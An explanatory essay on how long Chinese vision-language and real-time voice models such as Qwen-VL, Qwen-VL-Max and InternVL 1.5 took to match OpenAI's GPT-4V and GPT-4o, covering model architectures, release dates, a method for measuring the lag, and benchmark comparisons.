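# How long Chinese vision-language and real-time voice models took to match GPT-4V and GPT-4o

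## What GPT-4V and GPT-4o could do, and how such models are built

GPT-4V and GPT-4o are AI models from the American company OpenAI. GPT-4V, which reached ChatGPT users in September 2023, answers questions about pictures. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, also takes in speech and speaks back fast enough to hold a conversation. Chinese developers have since released models for the same tasks: Alibaba's Qwen-VL and Qwen-Omni, Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL, StepFun's Step-Audio, and the real-time voice in ByteDance's assistant Doubao. How long they took to catch up depends a good deal on which of GPT-4V's and GPT-4o's abilities they had to match.

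### What GPT-4V added to GPT-4

GPT-4 is a large language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It writes answers by predicting one token after another. The V in GPT-4V stands for vision. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) already described GPT-4 as accepting images and text in any mixture, and gave the example of a three-panel photograph of a phone adapter shaped like an old monitor plug. Asked what was funny, GPT-4 went through the panels and explained that nobody plugs a large, outdated connector into a small modern phone.

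Most users waited another six months to try this. OpenAI had finished training the model in 2022, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). From March 2023, the company tested image input with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people. The test had 16,000 testers requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day by September.

Yang, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) published the fullest early catalogue of what GPT-4V could do, *The Dawn of LMMs*. They tested the model on photographs of food and landmarks, charts, tables and long documents, and had it convert handwritten formulas into LaTeX typesetting code. They picked interesting examples and did not compute scores, and they warned that some of the harder cases might work only with a carefully written prompt. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of what GPT-4V could do at its best, but poor evidence of how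 often it did so.

OpenAI published exam scores for GPT-4 with and without image input. With image input, its score on the quantitative part of the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, rose from 157 to 163 out of 170. Its bar exam score did not change, and its score on one school mathematics contest fell from 36 points to 30. These exams consist mostly of text, so the scores are probably weak evidence of how well GPT-4 handled images.

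The system card lists more specific weaknesses. GPT-4V sometimes combined two neighbouring labels in a diagram into a term that does not exist. It missed characters and mathematical symbols, and could fail to recognise where things were in an image or what its colours stood for. It misidentified drugs such as fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their molecules. It could answer the same question about the same medical scan correctly once and wrongly the next time. When testers showed it state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. It also invented things, and one blind tester complained that it had confidently described a menu item that was not on the menu. It made guesses about people that no photograph can support, such as what job a woman has, and OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests.

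OpenAI also reported in its launch post, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), that the model transcribed English text well but did poorly with some other languages, especially those in non-roman scripts. It advised non-English users against relying on the model for transcription. Developers in China therefore had a lower standard to beat from the start on pictures containing Chinese text.

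### How a picture becomes something a language model can use

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides a typical vision-language model into three parts: a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers); a language model; and a mechanism that joins the two. OpenAI never published GPT-4V's design, so the best way to see how the parts fit together is to look at an open model. LLaVA, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, is one of the simplest.

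Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*) a 1024 by 1024 pixel photograph of a restaurant menu and asks how much the soup costs. The model first shrinks the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder then cuts the image into 576 square patches, 24 across and 24 down, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, then passes the vectors through layers that update each one using information from the others, so the vector for a patch holding half of a digit also carries information about the patch with the other half.

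The language model can't use these 576 vectors yet, because they don't live in the same space as its vectors for words. The connector converts them. In the first LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) sets out, this was a single matrix multiplication:

H = W · Z

Here Z holds the encoder's output, W is a matrix of numbers that training adjusts, and H holds the resulting tokens, each with as many entries as the language model's vector for a word. LLaVA-1.5 swaps the single matrix for a small two-layer network. After that nothing special happens. The language model receives 576 picture tokens along with the handful of tokens in the question, and predicts the first token of the answer, then the second, and so on. (Other designs squeeze the patches into fewer tokens first, or feed the picture into the language model's inner layers.)

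A letter 12 pixels tall in the original picture of the menu is 4 pixels tall after shrinking, and later processing cannot recover the price. The usual remedy is to cut a large picture into tiles, encode each separately, and add a shrunken copy of the whole for context. This takes more computation because the language model has to process the extra tokens. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports a set-up in which LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA, uses up to five groups of 576 tokens, or 2,880 in total, for one image.

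GPT-4o seems to do something similar, judging by its pricing. OpenAI bills a high-detail image as 85 tokens plus 170 for each 512-pixel tile, according to its developer guide *Images and vision*. The menu photograph would be scaled to 768 by 768 pixels, which takes four tiles, so it would be billed as 85 + 4 × 170 = 765 tokens. A page of 2048 by 4096 pixels takes six tiles, for a total of 1,105 tokens. At low detail, the model receives only a 512-pixel version of the image, billed at a flat 85 tokens. This pricing suggests that the model uses an overview plus tiles, but it is weak evidence of how the network works.

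Training a model like LLaVA takes little compute, because the encoder and the language model are already trained. Liu and colleagues first used 558,000 pairs of images and text to fit the connector to the language model, then 665,000 examples of instructions and questions about images to teach the combined model to behave as an assistant. Training took about a day on eight Nvidia A100 chips. They also changed one part of the setup at a time to see how the scores changed. On MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation about images, the largest single gain came from using a language model with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, which raised the score from 31.1 to 36.1. Raising the image resolution did not improve that score. These are small models and a single test, but the result suggests that much of a vision-language model's ability comes from its language model, and that a developer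 who already has a strong one has done a good part of the work.

### From three models in a row to one

ChatGPT got its first voice mode and image input on the same day in 2023. The voice mode was a cascade, a chain of separate models. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, transcribed what the user said, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model read the reply aloud.

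A cascade is easy to build and keeps the full intelligence of the text model, but everything has to pass through text. If a user sighs and says "great" about a cancelled flight, GPT-4 receives only the word "great". OpenAI wrote in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) that GPT-4 could not observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise this way, and could not produce sounds such as laughter or singing. Overlapping speech is a particular problem, since a plain transcript puts all the words in a single line. The chain is also slow, because each model waits for the one before it. Olivier Godement of OpenAI described the same two problems, delay and lost information, to VentureBeat.

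GPT-4o ("o" for "omni") replaced the chain with one network, which OpenAI trained on text, images and audio together. Such a model, which takes in audio and produces audio without a separate transcript stage, is a speech-to-speech model. OpenAI gave these response times:

| System | Response time |
| --- | --- |
| Voice mode with GPT-3.5 | 2.8 seconds on average |
| Voice mode with GPT-4 | 5.4 seconds on average |
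| GPT-4o | 0.32 seconds on average, 0.232 at best |

GPT-4o answered about 17 times faster than the GPT-4 cascade. *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (Chen and Yu, 2025) puts the gap between speakers in human conversation at about 0.2 seconds. OpenAI did not explain how it measured its response times, including whether it started timing when the user stopped talking or when the software decided that the user was done. The delay between those two moments can easily be longer than the 0.32 seconds reported for GPT-4o.

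OpenAI also demonstrated more in May 2024 than it released. On the day of the announcement, users got text and image input with text output, and OpenAI promised the voice mode for later. By August, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported on tests of the voice by outside experts. They heard GPT-4o speak some foreign languages with a non-native accent, and on rare occasions it suddenly imitated the user's own voice. Its vision still had familiar faults, with common mistakes in extracting text from scientific figures and in reading figures with many panels.

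### Who speaks when

A voice assistant has to decide when the speaker has finished, which engineers call endpoint detection. Suppose a user asks for a train to Shanghai on, pauses for a second to check a calendar, and then adds "Friday". If the detector waits for half a second of silence, the assistant asks "Which day?" just as the user is saying it. If it waits for two seconds, it catches "Friday", but every reply in the conversation starts at least two seconds late. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes this trade-off in OpenAI's earlier voice systems, and GPT-4o faced it too. The large model could start work only after a tiny separate model had guessed that the turn was over.

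A system that works this way is half-duplex, meaning that at any moment it either listens or speaks, like a walkie-talkie. A full-duplex system keeps listening while it speaks. It could murmur "mm-hm" during the pause and wait. If the user said "no, Saturday" halfway through the list of Friday trains, it could change course mid-sentence, and it could also recognize that a cough or an "uh-huh" is not a reason to stop. Developers build full-duplex systems in two ways, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026). Some add a mechanism that only decides when the system talks, and others train the speech model itself to handle the timing along with the words.

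Users could interrupt GPT-4o, but it was not full-duplex. A half-duplex model can allow interruptions if a separate detector notices a voice and stops playback. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, covers this workaround. Chen and Yu use the term pseudo-full-duplex for systems that imitate full duplex by switching quickly between listening and speaking. In *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), OpenAI classed Advanced Voice Mode, the ChatGPT feature that ran on GPT-4o, as turn-based and said that a brief pause or background noise could make it interrupt the user. ChatGPT became full-duplex only with GPT-Live in July 2026, and outside developers got access that September, as OpenAI announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*. A Chinese model therefore did not need full duplex to match GPT-4o, and one that had it before July 2026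 was ahead of ChatGPT in that respect.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI published far more about what these models could do than about how they worked. Its technical report on GPT-4 withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4V the same way as GPT-4, first to predict the next word in a large collection of text and images, some from the internet and some licensed, and then by fine-tuning on human judgements of its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) credits eight people with "architecture research" and points to four publications about the model, none of which describes an architecture. Two years later, *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025), an outside review, still classed GPT-4's training data and structure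 as undisclosed.

The GPT-4o system card lists training data up to October 2023, including web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio and video, some of it from commercial partners such as the picture agency Shutterstock. OpenAI did not disclose how much of each type it used, including how many hours of speech. It also did not publish the model's size or how the network represents sound.

These gaps held back some followers more than others. Anyone building a vision-language model could start from LLaVA, whose design was public in April 2023, months before most people could use GPT-4V, though they lacked OpenAI's data and scale. Developers also knew how to build a cascade, as Whisper was open source. The speech-to-speech part of GPT-4o was harder to copy. Researchers had already built dGSLM, a model that learned to take turns from raw recordings of conversation. In the comparison by Chen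 and Yu, it replies after about 0.33 seconds, close to human timing, but answers only 17% of their test questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. Quick replies were therefore possible before GPT-4o, but OpenAI left others to work out how to combine them with sensible answers.

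## How to measure the time a later model took to catch up

To put a number on a lag, someone has to choose a start date, choose a test that counts as catching up (a matching rule), and find the first Chinese model that passes it. The result is usually a range, because sensible people choose different start dates and different tests. As a formula, the lag is

L = min { t_m : s_m ≥ s* } − t₀

The lag is the time from the start date to the release of the first Chinese model that scores at least as high as the US model on the chosen test.

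Suppose a US model comes out in January and scores 60, and Chinese models score 52 in April, 61 in July and 75 in September. The lag is six months, because the July model is the first to pass 60. The September model's higher score doesn't change the lag. The lag is negative if a Chinese model passes the US model's score before the start date, t₀. If none has passed it yet, the lag is at least the time since t₀.

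### OpenAI's dates

OpenAI first showed image input on 14 March 2023, the day it announced GPT-4, according to ZME Science (2023). OpenAI called the feature a research preview, "not publicly available", and said it was working with a single partner. On 25 September it began rolling the feature out to paying ChatGPT users, which it expected to take two weeks. ETCentric's *ChatGPT Goes Multimodal* (2023) reported that in early October people on OpenAI's forums were still asking for access. Developers could use the model through OpenAI's API from 6 November, the date on OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023).

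GPT-4o is more complicated because OpenAI released it in stages. On 13 May 2024, the day it announced the model, OpenAI released text and image input in ChatGPT and the API and promised a test of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks". On 25 June it delayed the test by a month, as Digital Trends (2024) reported. A small group of subscribers got the voice mode on 30 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024). The voice mode was still an alpha, or early test version, on 14 September, when OpenAI's *Advanced Voice inaccessible to some alpha users* (2024) recorded a fault in it.

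OpenAI began the wider rollout on 24 September, to everyone on the Plus and Team plans outside the European Union, the United Kingdom and four other countries, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) announced access to the voice for developers. Live video and screen sharing followed on 12 December, according to OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT.

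| Event | Date | Days after the first showing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V: OpenAI shows image input | 14 March 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-4V: ChatGPT rollout begins | 25 September 2023 | 195 |
| GPT-4V: API access | 6 November 2023 | 237 |
| GPT-4o: announcement, with text and image input released | 13 May 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-4o: voice test with a small group | 30 July 2024 | 78 |
| GPT-4o: voice for Plus and Team subscribers | 24 September 2024 | 134 |
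| GPT-4o: voice in the API | 1 October 2024 | 141 |
| GPT-4o: live video in ChatGPT | 12 December 2024 | 213 |

The last column shows how many days shorter a lag becomes when counted from that event instead of from the first showing. The choice of start date can change a lag by 237 days (nearly eight months) for GPT-4V, 141 days for GPT-4o's voice and 213 days for its live video. For example, a Chinese model that passed a test on 1 September 2023 would be 171 days behind GPT-4V's March demonstration, but 24 days ahead of its ChatGPT rollout and 66 days ahead of its API release.

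Which of these start dates to use depends on the question. Rivals learn from a demonstration that something can be done, so its date is the natural start for measuring how fast they reacted. The public release date suits questions about what people could use. The API date matters mostly for testing, since running thousands of benchmark questions through a chat window is impractical.

For any one ability, changing the start date changes every Chinese model's lag by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which model came first. It does affect comparisons between vision, voice and text. ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4's text abilities on the day OpenAI announced them, so counting from the demonstration instead of the release adds 195 days to the vision lag and nothing to the text lag.

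### Why a release comes later than the capability

A laboratory may have a capability long before releasing it, so a release date is only an upper bound on when the laboratory acquired it. GPT-4V finished training in 2022, so OpenAI had had it for at least 268 days when the ChatGPT rollout began. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, outside testers had versions that took in and produced audio from early March 2024. That was about two months before the announcement and more than six months before most subscribers could use the voice.

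Call the time between having a capability and releasing it the holding time, h. Then

release lag = capability lag + (h_China − h_US)

The release lag equals the capability lag if both developers hold their finished models for the same time before release. If OpenAI held GPT-4V for 268 days and a Chinese developer held a matching model for 60, the release lag would be 208 days shorter than the capability lag. Outsiders seldom know either holding time well enough to correct for the difference, so release dates are a better guide to when users got a capability than to how far ahead a laboratory was.

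OpenAI also kept improving GPT-4V during the holding time, so not all of that time should count as a lead. OpenAI reported that the Be My Eyes testers noticed it got better at reading text and describing pictures and invented fewer things. Developers got a different model in November, GPT-4 Turbo with vision. OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo as the next generation of GPT-4. A researcher who tested "GPT-4V" through the API therefore measured a model that OpenAI had not shown in March, and pairing that score with the March date overstates the lag.

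This problem affects the voice dates less. OpenAI used the same version of GPT-4o for the Realtime API and Advanced Voice Mode, so an API test from October 2024 should be a fair guide to what subscribers were using.

### What counts as a match

Under the loosest matching rule, a Chinese model only needs to have the feature. The date is easy to find and hard to dispute, but the rule doesn't measure quality, so a model that accepts a photograph and describes it wrongly would pass. For voice, the rule hardly measures the time taken to match GPT-4o, because any cascade would pass by matching the voice mode ChatGPT already had before GPT-4o. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives that mode's launch date as 25 September 2023.

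The catch-up time also depends on how finely one divides the features. Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision* (2023) tested the model on a handful of tasks. GPT-4V explained a meme and worked through a trigonometry problem from a screenshot, but gave the wrong coordinates for a box around a dog. A Chinese model that could draw the box correctly would have been ahead of GPT-4V on that task from the day it was released, even if it failed at other tasks.

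Benchmark scores are better for most purposes, because other people can repeat the test and the result is a number that fits the formula. But a score has sampling error. Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a useful example. One version of OpenAI's voice model answered 65.6% of them correctly. The standard error of such a score is

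√(0.656 × 0.344 / 1000) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. Chinese models at 64% and 67% might be equally good, but only the second would pass.

Taking the earliest model that passes makes this worse. Suppose five Chinese models are each truly 1.5 points below s*. Each has about a 16% chance of passing by luck, so if their results are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one passes. The real figure is probably lower, because models that answer the same questions won't be fully independent. When many models have true scores just below s*, the formula tends to give a date slightly too early.

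Benchmarks also leave things out, especially for voice. OpenAI made many of its GPT-4o tests by turning written questions into synthetic speech, and in most of them it scored only the words of the reply. It warned that this misses varied intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. Handling these well is much of the reason to build a speech-to-speech model, so a model can score well on spoken reasoning questions and still be poor at conversation.

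In a blind preference test, people see or hear answers from a Chinese model and from GPT-4V or GPT-4o, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. The Chinese model matches if people choose it at least half the time. I expect this to be the most informative rule for voice, where timing and tone matter so much, but it is also the rule most easily swayed by a pleasing style.

Listeners may vote for a warm voice over a flat one even when only the flat one answers correctly. The result also depends on who votes and in what language. Nobody can run the comparison once a company has withdrawn the older model.

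The last common rule is availability to the public, which is closest to users' experience but depends on law and business decisions as well as ability. On 24 September 2024, for example, a subscriber in Paris could not use Advanced Voice, so any Chinese voice app that worked there that day would have been ahead locally, regardless of its quality.

### How a lag comes out wrong

Developers usually publish the first scores for their own models, and they have a lot of freedom in how they run the tests. For one vision benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-4 four worked examples and tuned the wording of the prompt on the validation set, a batch of questions reserved for such adjustments. This is a legitimate way to find out what a model can do, but if a rival model is then tested with a plain prompt, s* is too high for a fair comparison and the measured lag is too long. If a Chinese developer tests both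 models but tunes the prompt only for its own, the measured lag is too short.

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies, are in a model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of GPT-4's exam questions had appeared in its training, but considered the results representative. Later models are more exposed to contamination because tests and their answers have had more time to spread online, so it probably makes lags look shorter more often than longer. Saturation can also make lags look shorter. If nearly every good model scores 95% on a test, a newcomer that also scores 95% may still be well behind on harder work.

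The language of a test can make the match date earlier or later. GPT-4V is weak with non-roman scripts, so a test made only of Chinese documents sets a low s* and gives an early match. An English-only test leaves out the language that most users of a Chinese assistant will speak. Neither result is wrong unless it is presented as a general verdict.

The target can change when OpenAI releases a new voice model. *OpenAI releases gpt-realtime and updates API for voice applications* reports that gpt-realtime, released on 28 August 2025, scored 82.8% on Big Bench Audio, up from 65.6% for the previous version. A Chinese model that scored 70% would have beaten the previous version but fallen almost 13 points short of gpt-realtime. Someone who used the new score but still counted from 2024 would wrongly conclude that China had not caught up with GPT-4o, because the new score belongs to a model released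 almost a year later. The target changed again in July 2026 with the full-duplex GPT-Live.

Finally, people mistake demonstrations for products. Fortune (2024) reported that the audio frequently cut out while OpenAI's researchers were presenting GPT-4o in May 2024. Most subscribers waited another 134 days for its voice mode, and by then OpenAI had added five voices and improved the accents. A polished video from a Chinese company deserves the same caution, since it shows what a system did on one occasion that the company chose.

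### Rules for dating the Chinese models

The following rules avoid most of these errors:

1. Count from the public release: 25 September 2023 for GPT-4V, 13 May 2024 for GPT-4o's vision and 24 September 2024 for its voice. Where OpenAI demonstrated the ability earlier, count from that day as well, and give both results as a range.
2. Date a Chinese model from the day the public could use it or download its trained parameters. A demonstration or a technical paper alone does not count as a release.
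3. Keep s* fixed to the version of the US model that belongs to the start date, or the nearest version that anyone tested. A later US model gets its own start date and its own s*.
4. Prefer scores from an outside tester who ran both models in the same way. Where only the developer's figures exist, call the match a claim, and treat differences within the sampling error as ties.
5. State the language of the test. For voice, give separate dates for the first spoken conversation of any kind, the first speech-to-speech model and the first model to match GPT-4o's score.

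## Dating Chinese vision-language models against GPT-4V

Alibaba released Qwen-VL for anyone to download on 22 August 2023. If a model only has to accept a picture and answer questions about it to match GPT-4V, China was 161 days behind OpenAI's first demonstration of GPT-4's image input and 34 days ahead of the start of its rollout to ChatGPT users. The release date comes from the Qwen team's release notes, in a copy kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms. Alibaba told the press about the model three days later (Confino, 2023, *China leaps forward in the A.I. arms race*).

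### Qwen-VL

*Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with the same three-part design as LLaVA: a ready-made vision encoder with 1.9 billion parameters, a language model with 7.7 billion and a connector with 80 million.

The connector is the unusual part of Qwen-VL. The model resizes every picture to 448 by 448 pixels, and the encoder cuts that into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches of 14 pixels a side. The connector has 256 trained vectors, called queries. For each query, it scores all 1,024 patch vectors and outputs their average, weighted by those scores (cross-attention). The language model therefore gets 256 picture tokens, however detailed the picture is. Averaging can lose information about where things were in the picture, so the team also added codes for each patch's position.

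Alibaba trained the model in three stages:

1. It froze the language model and trained the encoder and connector on 1.4 billion pairs of images and text, at only 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It raised the resolution to 448, unfroze everything and trained on seven tasks at once, with about 77 million examples. Reading text in images was the largest task, with 24.8 million.
3. It froze the encoder and used 350,000 examples of instructions and dialogue to produce the chatbot version, Qwen-VL-Chat.

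The second stage also taught Qwen-VL grounding, or linking words to places in a picture. The model writes the corners of a box as ordinary text, in thousandths of the picture's width and height. In an example from the release notes, it captions a photograph of a woman and her dog on a beach and gives the dog's box as (219,424),(576,896). On one validation set of RefCOCO, where a model must find the object a phrase describes, Qwen-VL got 89.4% right. GPT-4V had failed Roboflow's single test of grounding, so this is the skill on which a Chinese model was most likely ahead of GPT-4V from the start.

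Qwen-VL was much weaker than GPT-4V at reading. It scored 65.1% on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, while GPT-4V scored 88.4%. It was about 13 points behind on charts. It did even worse on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports that Qwen-VL-Chat scored 35.9% on the 900 validation questions and GPT-4V scored 56.8%. GPT-4 scored 34.9% without seeing the images, about the same as Qwen-VL-Chat did with them.

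Before the rollout, Qwen-VL beat GPT-4V's published score on one benchmark, VQAv2, which asks simple questions about everyday photographs. It scored 79.5% to GPT-4V's 77.2%. I wouldn't make much of this, because Alibaba had trained Qwen-VL on questions from VQAv2's training set, while OpenAI reported its result as zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) warns that scores from models tuned for a benchmark aren't directly comparable with zero-shot results.

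Bai and colleagues planned to make the model bigger, train it on more data and raise the resolution. They also wanted to add speech and video.

### Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max

Alibaba's next two models were closed, so people could use them through a website, an app or an API but could not download them. Qwen-VL-Plus first appears in the release notes on 28 November 2023, when it took first place among single models on DocVQA. Qwen-VL-Max followed on 18 January 2024. Both accept images of more than a million pixels, about five times as many as Qwen-VL's 448 by 448.

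The GPT-4V scores below are the original ones. The first four come from OpenAI's March 2023 table (the data company Labelbox keeps a copy). The other three tests aren't in that table, so their scores are later measurements.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL | Qwen-VL-Plus | Qwen-VL-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocVQA: scanned documents | 88.4 | 65.1 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| TextVQA: text in photographs | 78.0 | 63.8 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
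| ChartQA: charts | 78.5 | 65.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AI2D: science diagrams | 78.2 | 62.3 | 75.9 | 79.3 |
| MMMU: college-level questions | 56.8 | 35.9 (Chat) | 45.2 | 51.4 |
| MathVista: mathematics with figures | 49.9 | – | 43.3 | 51.0 |
| MMBench-CN: questions in Chinese | 73.9 | – | 68.0 | 75.1 |

Qwen-VL-Max beat GPT-4V on everything here except MMMU. Apart from DocVQA, though, it won by only 1.1 to 1.5 points. The version of MathVista used here has 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the mathematics result is a tie. (Another copy of Alibaba's table gives Qwen-VL-Max 50.0% on that test.)

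These are also mostly Alibaba's own figures, so under the rules set out earlier they count as claims. The best supported is the DocVQA result, which Alibaba entered on an outside competition's leaderboard. OpenAI gave GPT-4V four worked examples for ChartQA, which favours GPT-4V in that comparison. But the original Qwen-VL was trained on questions from ChartQA, DocVQA and TextVQA, and Plus and Max probably were too, which would favour the Qwen models.

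Alibaba claimed a particular advantage in Chinese. However, GPT-4V came first, with about 30%, in *CMMU* (2024), a benchmark of Chinese school exam questions with pictures that appeared in the same month as Qwen-VL-Max. This is compatible with Alibaba's result on MMBench-CN. That benchmark mostly tests whether a model can recognize what is in a picture, while exam questions also require solving a problem, so which model is better in Chinese depends on the test.

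### InternVL and its large encoder

Shanghai AI Laboratory and its university partners focused instead on the vision encoder. Language models had grown to hundreds of billions of parameters, but the encoders attached to them still had about one billion or fewer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *InternVL* that connecting such a small encoder through a thin connector left much of the language model's capacity unused. In December 2023 they presented InternViT-6B, an encoder with 5.9 billion parameters that they had trained from the beginning to work with a language model.

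Chen and colleagues first used contrastive training on 4.98 billion image-caption pairs, having removed the worst from an initial 6.03 billion. Given a thousand captioned photographs, for example, the encoder turns each photograph into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. Training then moves each photograph's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other 999.

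A contrastive model can tell which caption fits a picture but can't write one, so in the second stage the team trained the system to generate text, using 1.03 billion of the better pairs. The connector was very large, an 8-billion-parameter language model with 96 added queries that collect information from the picture. In the third stage, they attached a chat model and trained on about 4 million examples of instructions and questions.

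By version 1.5, InternVL had gone back to a small connector network like the one in LLaVA-1.5, but its developers kept improving the encoder, InternViT, and moved it from one language model to another without trouble.

It is harder to say whether the encoder's size made the difference. The best evidence is a comparison between InternVL 1.2 and LLaVA-NeXT. Both have language models with 34 billion parameters, but InternVL 1.2's encoder has 6 billion parameters and LLaVA-NeXT's has 0.3 billion. InternVL 1.2 scored higher on 9 of 11 benchmarks. However, the developers left out tests of reading text, where LLaVA-NeXT's higher resolution would have helped it, and the two models had different training data. The developers said the comparison was not entirely fair.

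### How InternVL 1.5 handles a large picture

InternVL 1.2 was poor at reading documents. It scored 57.7% on DocVQA, lower than the much smaller Qwen-VL. Both models resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?*, 2024) fixed this in InternVL 1.5 by cutting images into tiles.

In the paper's example, a picture is 800 pixels wide and 1,300 high. The program first picks the grid of tiles whose proportions are closest to the picture's. In training it allows up to 12 tiles, which can form 35 different grids. The picture's ratio of width to height is 800/1300 ≈ 0.62, and the closest available grid is two tiles wide and three high, with a ratio of 0.67. A grid three wide and five high would be closer, but it needs 15 tiles.

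Each tile is 448 pixels square, so the program stretches the picture slightly, to 896 by 1,344, and cuts it into six tiles. It also adds a 448-by-448 thumbnail of the whole picture.

The encoder turns each tile into 1,024 patch vectors, as in Qwen-VL. InternVL 1.5 then merges every two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one, which leaves 256 tokens per tile:

(6 tiles + 1 thumbnail) × 256 = 1,792 tokens

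Splitting the image into tiles keeps a 12-pixel-tall letter at about that size instead of shrinking it to about 4 pixels, but uses seven times as many image tokens.

Some pictures fit several grids equally well. A square picture, for example, fits grids of 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 tiles. The program then prefers a grid with no more than twice the picture's area, so that it doesn't enlarge a small icon into nine blurry tiles. The largest grid in training gives 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens. Users can run the model with up to 40 tiles, or 10,496 tokens, although training didn't include that many.

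Chen and colleagues found that using more tiles raised scores on tests of documents, infographics and text in photographs, but slightly lowered them on MMMU and science diagrams.

### InternVL 1.5 against the closed models

OpenGVLab, a group at Shanghai AI Laboratory, released InternVL 1.5 for download on 18 April 2024. The table compares it with four closed American models. The scores are from the InternVL 1.5 paper, except GPT-4V's infographics score, which is from OpenAI's March 2023 table.

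| Benchmark | InternVL 1.5 | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Claude 3 Opus | Grok-1.5V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocVQA (documents) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 85.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.8 | 78.5 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 76.1 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 72.5 | 75.1 | 72.7 | – | – |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 80.6 | 78.0 | 73.5 | – | 78.1 |
| OCRBench (reading text, out of 1,000) | 724 | 645 | – | 694 | – |
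| AI2D (science diagrams) | 80.7 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 66.0 | 61.4 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 53.5 | 49.9 | 52.1 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| MMBench-CN (questions in Chinese) | 82.0 | 74.4 | – | 59.2 | – |
| CCBench (Chinese culture) | 69.8 | 46.5 | – | 26.3 | – |
| HallusionBench (resisting false impressions) | 49.3 | 46.5 | – | 37.8 | – |
| MM-Vet (open-ended questions) | 62.8 | 67.6 | – | 58.1 | – |
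| MMMU (college-level questions) | 45.2 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 53.6 |

InternVL 1.5 had a clear lead over all four models at reading charts, and a very large one over GPT-4V on Chinese culture. It was 11.6 points behind GPT-4V on MMMU, so OpenGVLab's announcement was a bit generous in listing MMMU among the benchmarks on which the model was "approaching" GPT-4V and Gemini Pro.

The paper's comparison has no GPT-4V score for infographics, although OpenAI had published one. This is the only document or chart test on which InternVL 1.5 would have scored below GPT-4V. On 28 April, OpenGVLab reported 75.74% on that benchmark, just above GPT-4V's 75.1%.

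InternVL 1.5 was also well behind GPT-4V in conversation. ConvBench gives a model three linked tasks about a picture (perceive, reason, create) and measures how often a judge prefers its answers to a human's. The judge preferred InternVL 1.5's answers 17.7% of the time and GPT-4V's 39.5%. These tasks are probably closer to what people do with a chatbot than answering simple questions about a chart.

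InternVL 1.5's training data, like Qwen-VL's, included questions from ChartQA, DocVQA, TextVQA and AI2D. The model was therefore trained on the format of these four benchmarks, though not necessarily on the test questions, so its lead over GPT-4V on them probably overstates how much better it would be on an unfamiliar invoice.

### Why MMMU took longer

Chinese developers seem to have caught up with GPT-4V in reading text in images well before they caught up in college-level reasoning. The change from InternVL 1.2 to 1.5 suggests why. OpenGVLab added tiling and more training on text in images, but it also replaced the 34-billion-parameter language model with a 20-billion-parameter one. The DocVQA score rose from 57.7% to 90.9%, while the MMMU score fell from 51.6% to 45.2%. Chen and colleagues attributed the fall to the smaller language model. Too much changed at once to be sure, but the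 explanation fits GPT-4V's own errors on MMMU. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of them and attributed 35% to perception, the only kind that sharper images would fix, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning.

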